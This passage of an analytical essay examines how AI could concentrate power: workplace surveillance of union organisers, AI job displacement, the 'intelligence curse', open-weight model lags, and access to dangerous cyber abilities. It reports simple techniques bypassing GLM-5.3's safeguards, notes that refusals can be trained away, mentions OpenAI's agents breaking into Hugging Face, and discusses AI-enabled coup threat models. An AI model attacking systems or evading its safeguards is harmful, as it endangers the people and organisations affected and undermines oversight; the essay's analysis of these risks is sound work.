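Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers, 20 of whom are organising a union. A model analyses their messages, breaks and movements, and flags 90% of the organisers and 5% of everyone else. Its list has 18 organisers and 49 other people, so about one in four people on it is an organiser. In the earlier national example, a far more accurate model produced a list on which only one in 26 people was an organiser. An employer searches a much smaller group, so it can use a less accurate model. Dismissing the 67 people on the list could break US labour law, but the employer could instead put them on different shifts so that they seldom meet. That may also be illegal if the aim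 is to break up a union.

The best-documented case, Amazon's campaign against a union at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, involved simpler technology. *Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025) draws on court documents and interviews with workers to study the campaign. According to Boguslaw (2025), who reported on the findings, Amazon sent anti-union messages through the devices that direct warehouse work. It also used them to ask questions that workers thought were meant to identify union supporters. At mandatory anti-union meetings, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records.

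Amazon also temporarily made conditions more humane, which Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". When software sets the pace, a company can relax it across a whole warehouse before a vote without persuading every supervisor, and could tighten it again afterwards.

*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that surveillance was one of several recurring uses of technology against organising at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. Its case studies cover a few prominent disputes, so they show what employers can do but not how many votes a union loses as a result.

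Workers still have some influence over what their employers install. Firms in the OECD survey that hadn't adopted algorithmic management most often gave cost as the reason. In every country except the United States, the second most common reason was resistance from staff.

### Laws and agreements about monitoring at work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes furthest, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the law aims to make algorithmic management more transparent and keep it under human oversight. The directive bans platforms from using personal data to predict whether people will exercise rights such as joining a union, which would rule out a list like the one at the warehouse. It also requires a human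 to make any decision to close a worker's account.

The directive also makes it easier for platform workers to claim the rights of employees. If a platform controls how someone works, the law presumes they are an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text lets each country decide what counts, according to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*. A government that defines control narrowly could leave many riders self-employed. Some governments were also slow to act. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported before the deadline that Hungary hadn't yet taken any steps.

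A warehouse worker with an ordinary employment contract gets none of these protections from the directive, even if software controls the whole shift. The Joint Research Centre suggests extending the debate to such workers, and the European Commission has been considering a broader initiative on algorithmic management. The EU's AI Act covers some of the same tools, but only those that use AI.

American workers have fewer protections. In 2025, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. *Who's Got the Power?* (2026), a report by the privacy campaign group EPIC, calls on Congress to pass the Stop Spying Bosses Act. It also calls for the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organise, to presume that the more intrusive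 kinds of electronic surveillance are illegal and to make employers disclose all of their monitoring.

Unions can negotiate limits without waiting for a new law. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a survey in which about 38% of American union members said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. Only about one US worker in ten belongs to a union, so those members are roughly 4% of the workforce. The most common provisions require the employer to tell workers about the tools. Notice helps a union object, but it doesn't stop the employer from using them.

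Euronews (2025) reports that the union federation Uni Europa counted 23 collective agreements in Europe that mention algorithmic management. European unions often can't afford experts who understand the software, so an employer can come to negotiations with data on every worker while the union struggles to find out what the system measures.

Stronger labour institutions may still limit the harm to workers. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) compared EU countries and found that these systems were linked to worse jobs almost only in central and eastern Europe. In western Europe they generally made no difference to job quality. The paper concludes that labour market institutions are key to preventing harm. That is plausible, but the two regions also differ in wages and industries, and comparing countries can't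 easily separate the effects of those differences from the effects of institutions.

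## If AI replaces workers, do they lose political influence too?

Workers would probably lose some political influence if AI took over most of their work, because they could no longer put pressure on employers and governments by refusing to work. In an established democracy, their votes could still protect them. The worst outcome would require AI to displace workers on a large scale, income to shift from workers to owners, and political influence to shift with it. So far, the only good evidence is of fewer jobs for young people in some office occupations, and researchers disagree about how much of that AI caused.

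### Has AI displaced workers so far?

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

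They also caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. In September 2023, five months after the decline began, only 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). So AI probably didn't start the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

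Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in a worker's place, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to help the worker.

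The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The researchers treat the gap as an early warning rather than proof that AI is the cause.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in unemployment figures and didn't find it. They used a US household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those in previous summers, with older graduates and with young people without a degree. Unemployment among recent graduates hadn't risen significantly in any of these comparisons, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

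Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. That graduate has lost pay and a career, which matters, but can still quit or go on strike.

The junior share of a company's staff can fall without juniors losing jobs. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare the foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates elsewhere. The junior share fell at the adopters, but mainly because the number of senior staff rose.

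Other studies find almost no effect. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI to official pay records up to December 2024. It ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. The study is careful, but its data end before AI agents became common.

In a more recent Census Bureau survey, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of American firms said AI hadn't changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it. These figures count firms, not jobs, and a manager who hired fewer people because of AI may not think of that as a reduction.

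### Why a machine can do the task and not take the job

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, talk to other doctors and sign reports. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks like this, so automating one task needn't eliminate the job.

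Even so, an AI system can displace workers without doing anyone's whole job. If a non-agentic model halves the time an analyst takes to write a report, a firm that wants the same number of reports needs half as many analysts. But the firm still needs all its analysts if cheaper reports lead clients to order twice as many. Demand for scans has grown as the population has aged, which helps explain why radiologists did so well.

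The labour economist Guy Berger expects a lot of unpleasant disruption but no lasting mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) asks what all the extra output would be for if very fast growth came with mass unemployment. That is a fair question, but it doesn't rule out such a world, since the extra output could go to whatever the owners of AI want.

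The evidence so far concerns AI that does parts of jobs. We can learn much less from it about AI that could do whole jobs, which would generally have to be agentic.

### How income could move from workers to owners

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo helped to popularise a way of modelling automation in which production is a list of tasks. In a simple version, buyers spend an equal share of their money on each task, however cheap it becomes. The money goes to workers if people do the task and to owners if machines do it. Labour's share of income, s, is therefore the share of tasks that people still do, and average pay is

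w = sY/L,

where Y is total output and L is the number of workers.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, 100 workers and an output of $10 million. People do 60 of the tasks, so they receive 60% of the income, or $60,000 each. AI then takes over 20 of their tasks, and the workers who did them move to the remaining 40. Nobody is unemployed, but labour's share of income falls to 40%. Whether pay rises or falls depends on how much AI raises output.

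| | Labour's share | Output | Average pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | $10 million | $60,000 | $4 million |
| After, with no growth | 40% | $10 million | $40,000 | $6 million |
| After, with 50% growth | 40% | $15 million | $60,000 | $9 million |
| After, with 100% growth | 40% | $20 million | $80,000 | $12 million |

In the last row, workers earn a third more than before, but the owners' income has tripled. That could still weaken workers politically, because power is relative. The owners' income has risen from two-thirds of the workers' income to one and a half times it, and owners can spend some of that money on campaigns, lobbyists and newspapers.

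New tasks can restore labour's share if people do enough of them. To get back to 60% in this example, the economy would need 50 new tasks that only people can do, since people would then do 90 tasks out of 150. If people did only 80% of the new tasks, it would need 100. If they did 60% or less, their share would never return to 60%, however many new tasks appeared.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers in Denmark had created new tasks for workers, including producing content with AI, overseeing AI and building it into the business. But these tasks will help workers only as long as AI can't do them, and companies already use AI models to check the output of other models.

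The model assumes that spending on each task stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. If AI makes translation almost free, people may spend what they save on restaurant meals, which would raise the share of income that goes to cooks and waiters. This can continue only while people still do some things that machines don't.

Much therefore depends on whether automation stops before it covers every task. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as the share of tasks that need people shrinks. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, that share falls sharply and then levels off, and wages fall but later recover. Drago and Laine say that wages plummet "by default". That is too strong, because nobody yet knows whether some tasks will still need people.

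Pay shows little sign of falling yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting how many young people they employed rather than their base pay, and the Danish study found no effect on earnings. Neither study measures labour's share of national income, so they can't rule out that owners have taken most of the gains.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the powerful with votes or revolt. A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to provide schools, roads and honest courts. A company that needs engineers has to pay them well.

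If AI did nearly all the work, both would lose this incentive. The government could live on taxes from AI companies, and educating a child would bring it no extra revenue. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. They think it undermines the common reply that people will always want human teachers. Parents might well want human teachers, but a government with no use for educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

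The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. Oil supplies about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, while taxes on companies of all kinds supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share that comes from companies, because a country whose budget began to look like an oil state's would be at risk. This is a useful test, and finance ministries already publish the numbers.

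But oil states differ greatly. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each had one autocrat for decades and later earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to nine in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained very poor.

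Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but don't think that threat will help people under an autocrat with advanced AI, because the autocrat could find rebels early and defend the palace with drones. A ruler who shares money out of fear can also stop once the fear has gone, which is why people can't rely on a ruler's promises in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of repression and concession.

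Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because it won't run out and could replace soldiers and officials. The second difference matters more. An oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, and so would a state with only non-agentic AI.

The public may be in a better position with AI than with oil. Oil money often goes straight to the state, while AI profits go first to private companies, so a ruler would need their owners' cooperation. Political scientists also still argue about the resource curse itself. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian.

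### Losing influence without a coup

Drago and Laine emphasise the incentives of powerful people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that the public could lose control of the state even if nobody set out to take it. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over those roles, elections may continue, but the state will have less reason to respond to voters.

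Suppose a country's wage tax revenue shrinks over ten years, until three AI companies pay for most of its budget. The finance minister starts consulting the companies before every budget, because losing one of them would mean closing hospitals. The ministry also relies on AI forecasts, which officials have stopped checking because they are usually right. After ten years, a phone call from one of the companies influences the government more than a demonstration by 100,000 people, even though each decision was sensible and nobody abolished any rights.

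Kulveit and colleagues think that influence in one area would spread to others. AI companies could use their wealth to shape laws, and the new laws could make them wealthier. Countries would find it hard to stop replacing workers with AI, because any country that did might fall behind the others. None of this requires AI that seeks power, so making AI non-agentic wouldn't prevent it, though it could slow the process because more of the work would still need people.

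History offers some support for the idea that people's influence depends on how useful they are. Drago and Laine describe research on how effective but scarce bronze weapons helped small warrior elites dominate. When iron made it possible to arm many men, power spread and inequality fell. But those changes took centuries, and we can't infer from a few ancient examples how quickly a modern democracy would stop responding to its voters. Kulveit and colleagues don't try to estimate the speed. If the change were as gradual as their title suggests, voters would have several elections in which to notice it.

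### Did workers' protests bring democracy?

If workers' usefulness gives them political influence, their protests should have brought democracy more often than other people's. Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig tested this in *Who Revolts?* (2019). They recorded which social groups took part in campaigns against governments around the world between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow when industrial workers dominated a campaign. The middle classes also seemed to help, but the evidence for industrial workers was more robust.

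Industrial workers can stop production, and they already know one another from the factory and the union. Poland's communist government recognised the independent union Solidarity in 1980 after shipyard workers in Gdańsk and many others went on strike. The government then banned the union under martial law, but after another wave of strikes in 1988, it agreed to talks that led to partly free elections the next year.

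The link between workers and democracy may partly reflect other factors, because countries with many factories also tend to have more cities, schools and newspapers, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of strikes. Poland's government had also lost the protection of the Soviet Union. But even if workplaces matter because people organise in them rather than because strikes are costly, losing those workplaces would still weaken the opposition.

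The power to strike doesn't fall in proportion to labour's share of income. Suppose a port employs 1,000 dockers and earns $1 million a day. After automation it needs only 50 technicians, but a strike by all 50 would close it just as completely. The technicians may be in a stronger position than the dockers were, but the owner can now avoid a strike for much less money. An extra $100,000 a year for each technician would cost $5 million, or five days' revenue, while the same raise for 1,000 dockers would have cost 100 days' revenue. The technicians would also have little reason to demand anything for the 950 people who used to work there.

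AI is affecting office work first, so people who do physical work may keep their political influence for longer. A non-agentic model can do much of a junior analyst's work, but it can't drive a lorry or repair a power line. A government could therefore stop needing most office workers and still face a strike by drivers and electricians, though they might not strike on anyone else's behalf.

### Votes, spending and shares

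An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a banker's. Retired people don't earn wages either, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. So people who lose their jobs to AI could vote for parties that promise to tax its owners, whom they would outnumber.

Norway is the best evidence that this can work. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the country has stayed democratic. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. The countries likely to automate first include many such democracies.

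But Norway is only a partial test. The government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, offices and army. Its success shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't depend on its voters, but not that it can survive when the government needs neither their taxes nor their work.

Pessimists reply that voting rights themselves depend on ordinary people being useful, because a ruler who doesn't need ordinary people can ignore an election. This is plausible if the ruler has AI soldiers, but much less plausible if the ruler has only non-agentic AI and still needs human guards.

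People also have influence as consumers, since companies want their money. Drago and Laine think this influence would fade along with wages. The economy could increasingly produce what governments and the very rich want, such as military power or a colony on Mars. But people can spend a pension or a dividend as easily as a wage, so businesses would keep competing for ordinary customers as long as those customers had some income. Their influence would be less secure if a government supplied most of that income, because it could also reduce it.

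Many workers own shares through pension funds, and those shares would gain value if income shifted from workers to owners. But the shares give workers little control, because fund managers usually cast the votes. Large owners would have more influence, since a government that depended on a few AI companies for revenue would have to listen to them. This would limit the government's power without giving any to the public. In selectorate theory, the owners would replace taxpayers in the "winning coalition", the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power.

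### What governments could do about lost jobs

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes responding to job losses from AI with wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and training grants. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would add a universal basic income or universal capital accounts. He gives no estimate of how well these measures would work. His company sells the technology that would displace workers, which gives him a reason to prefer compensation to limits on AI, but he also calls lasting job loss dangerous and says that society should do everything it can to minimise it.

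Wage insurance pays people part of the income they lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. If a translator moved from a $70,000 job to a $50,000 one, a scheme that covered half the difference would pay $10,000 a year. That would make the change less painful and encourage people to go back to work quickly.

But wage insurance and incentives against layoffs both protect people who already have jobs. If the main problem is that employers aren't hiring young people, as the payroll evidence suggests, these policies don't address it. Wage insurance can't help a graduate who has never been hired, because there is no previous wage to insure. Rewarding firms for keeping staff may even make them more cautious about hiring. A subsidy for hiring and training beginners would fit the evidence better.

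Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use some of the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when they have several job offers. Full employment would preserve some of their bargaining power, which cash payments wouldn't do directly. Still, a strike by carers hurts patients and their families more than it hurts the owners of AI, and a government could stop funding the jobs.

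The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposes in *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* that the EU test its welfare, tax and democratic systems against a scenario in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years. One question is whether tax revenue would hold up if profits soared while employment fell. The test would cost little and be useful even if the scenario never happened, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to fix any weaknesses it revealed.

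### Is an income secure without leverage?

In the task model, suppose automation continues until people do only five of the 100 tasks and output reaches $50 million. Each person then earns $25,000 in wages, and the owners receive $47.5 million. A 20% tax on the owners' income would give each person another $95,000, for a total of $120,000, twice what they earned before automation.

Almost 80% of that income would depend on the government's decision to keep paying it. If AI could do the last five tasks nearly as well as people, a strike would cost the owners very little. In a working democracy, people could still vote out a government that cut the payment, but under a ruler who didn't need their votes, they would have to rely on the ruler's generosity to keep receiving it.

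Drago and Laine make a similar objection to the argument that AI will create enough wealth for everybody. They grant that abundance would soften the effects of inequality, but argue that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. A country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might also fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. Whether this happens depends on how easily companies can move abroad and how close the race is, but the possibility gives governments an excuse to cut payments.

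Alaska shows how an income of this kind can shrink even in a democracy, because the people who receive it don't control its size. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. The dividend remains popular, and voters then elected a governor who had promised to pay it in full, but the legislature has generally paid less than the old formula required.

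Owning shares could be more secure than receiving government payments. With a universal capital account, each person would hold shares in their own name, and a government that wanted them back would have to confiscate property from millions of people at once. The accounts would need some limits on selling, since people short of money might sell their shares to the already rich. The shares would also need to carry voting rights, or their owners would have an income but no say in what the companies did.

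A public fund that owned part of each AI company would avoid the problem of people selling their shares, and it could vote as a single large shareholder. However, whoever ran the government would control that vote. This seems safe in Norway, but in a country whose leader was already trying to escape parliament's control, a large stake in the AI companies would give the leader more power. A mixture of individual accounts and a fund outside the leader's control would be safer there.

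Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful by favouring technology that helps workers over technology that replaces them. That would protect workers' leverage as well as their income, but it is hard to think of tools that would keep people useful once AI could do the whole job better alone. If no such tools exist, the timing of the other remedies matters a great deal, because workers are much more able to win shares, voting rights and legal guarantees while employers still need them and strikes still work.

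## Will competition and open models keep power spread out?

Competition and open models will probably keep ordinary AI available to almost everyone, but that won't be enough to keep power spread out. Anyone can download a model that is only a few months behind the best on the market. But a few organisations get the most dangerous abilities first, and a government that uses the same model as its citizens still has police, records and legal powers that they don't.

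### Why AI might spread widely

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Meta among the companies that make them. A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded, so no company or government could easily cut off everyone's access.

These models are also cheap. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best one scores three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and costs 60% as much. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports Mozilla's technology chief as saying that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

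In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect gradual change. They argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners at first gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they rearranged whole factories around many small motors.

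If AI spreads that slowly, nobody suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage, and courts, rivals and voters have time to respond. This argument is mainly about how fast institutions change, so rapid progress in AI models doesn't refute it. But Narayanan and Kapoor count concentration of power and mass surveillance among the risks of AI, even if AI is a normal technology.

Some institutions will also adopt AI faster than others. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and insurers before it uses a new model, while a secret police force may need only its minister's approval. Chinese police bought more facial recognition within three months of local unrest. If ministries adopt AI quickly while courts and parliaments take ten years, the delay will weaken the institutions that are supposed to restrain the ministries.

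### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

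Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

Open models' lag in cyber security matters more for dangerous uses. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

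| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber security, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber security, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

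The shorter lags may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and it will then do better on the test than on real work.

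These comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival three months behind the public version is six months behind the company.

### Who owns the chips and data centres?

Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips, and few companies make or own them. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29% of the cloud computing market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group.

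Competition regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. The three cloud companies contribute 29² + 20² + 13², or 1,410, and their smaller rivals add little. Nvidia alone contributes at least 3,600 to the total for chips. So companies have more choice when renting computers than when buying the chips inside them.

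Ownership is also concentrated by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample and China had 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80%, while the share owned by governments and universities shrank. The sample covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and companies have built a great deal since, so these figures are rough.

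High fixed costs favour the biggest developers. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. It compares AI development to a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on training and $1 per million tokens on running their models. If one sells 1,000 trillion tokens and the other sells a tenth as many, their average costs per million tokens are $2 and $11 respectively.

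Open-weight models can break this monopoly, because a hosting company can run one for $1 per million tokens without having paid for the training. But then the developer has trouble earning back the $1 billion it spent on training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) therefore suggests that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It adds that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which a developer doesn't automatically receive when people run its model on their own computers.

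### What if AI speeds up its owner's research?

Forethought argues that a lag of a few months could mean an enormous gap in ability once AI can do AI research. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of the leader's research. By the time the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old speed. The gap in ability has tripled, even though the follower is still only four months behind.

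The follower might do better than this if it could copy published ideas or train on answers from the leader's model. The speed-up might also be smaller, since experiments need chips and take time however clever the researcher is. But the leader could extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its rivals or sabotaging them. A non-agentic system could speed up research by suggesting experiments and predicting their results, but replacing the researchers would require agents.

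Replacing employees with AI would also concentrate power within companies. Hundreds of employees now need access to their company's best model to do their jobs. If AI did that work, Forethought warns, a few executives could end up as the only people with full access, and they might be able to hide how capable the model was. Competition among five such companies would stop any one of them from dominating the others, but it would do much less to protect everybody outside them.

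### Why the same model doesn't give everyone the same power

Suppose a ministry and the 1,500 organisers of a protest movement use the same open-weight model, and it doubles what each side can do. The ministry can now investigate 2,000 people a month instead of 1,000, and the organisers can prepare 20 legal challenges instead of 10. The ratio between their capacities hasn't changed, but the ministry can now investigate every organiser each month, when before it could investigate only 1,000 of them.

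The ministry can also give the model phone records and tax returns, while the organisers have only what they know or can find in public sources. The ministry has legal authority too, so a bank would obey its order to freeze an account but not one from the organisers, even though the model could draft the order equally well for either side.

The side with more money can also use more AI. At $0.10 per million tokens, a ministry with $10 million can process 100 trillion tokens, while an activist with $100 can process one billion. Most people can't run the best open models at home, so they have to rent a computer from somebody else. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 20 ordinary laptops.

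Still, wide access reduces the advantage of expertise. A tenants' group that could never afford a lawyer may gain more from a model that gives competent legal advice than a ministry that already employs 200 lawyers. The tenants would be worse off if only the ministry had the model.

### What did restricting Claude Mythos Preview achieve?

Some AI abilities are dangerous in anyone's hands. Restricting them gives more power to whoever keeps access, but releasing them helps criminals and hostile governments. Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks that exploited them by itself. That made it an agent, but a non-agentic tool that only listed the flaws would raise the same problem, because skilled attackers could build the attacks themselves.

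Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Instead, it gave about 150 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, 2026). In an Anthropic article, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards, to the public and kept Mythos restricted.

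The head start lasted less than five months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners test the model first. Then anyone could download it. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress this difference. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train its refusals away, so better safeguards might not have helped for long.

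The five months helped only organisations that could fix flaws in that time. A bank that fixes a flaw within 60 days of a warning gained a lot, while a hospital that takes 200 days was still exposed when GLM-5.3 was released. Chmura expected more attacks on flaws that were already known but not yet fixed.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a warning from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren reads the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think they can keep these abilities away from attackers. If so, strengthening computer systems makes more sense than relying on restricting models. But the 10,000 vulnerabilities suggest that a temporary restriction can give people time to strengthen those systems.

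Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems could stop millions of other attacks. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

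The restriction also gave Anthropic the power to decide who would be safer. The organisations it chose included the US government, which both defends its own computers and breaks into foreign ones, and a list of flaws is equally useful for either purpose.

### Who should have access to dangerous abilities?

*AI-Enabled Coups* has a matrix comparing four options for who gets access to an ability: no one, one actor, several trusted actors, or everyone. It considers the risks of a coup and of proliferation, meaning that terrorists or foreign adversaries get the ability. Forethought rates the risk of a coup very high when only one actor has access, and strongly advises against that option. The other entries below follow from its reasoning.

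| Who has access | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, if nobody can bypass the block | Low, on the same condition |
| One actor | Very high | Fairly low |
| Several trusted actors | Lower, because they can check each other | Higher, because there are more places to steal it from |
| Everyone | Lowest, because no one has exclusive access | Highest |

Once a model exists, it is hard to deny everyone access to it, although that looks like the safest option. The developer still holds the weights, and if only its chief executive can bypass a block on using the model, one actor still has access.

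Letting several trusted actors hold a model may be better than limiting it to one or giving it to everyone. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance a year of leaking the model, and a 50% chance of raising the alarm if another holder abuses it. With one holder, the yearly risk of a leak is 2%, but nobody else is in a position to notice abuse. With five, the risk of a leak rises to about 10%, but the chance that the other four all stay silent about abuse is only 6%. With 150, someone would almost certainly raise the alarm, but the risk of a leak is 95%. Most of the protection against abuse therefore comes from the first few holders. This depends on their being independent, so five officials who all owe their jobs to the president might provide hardly any protection.

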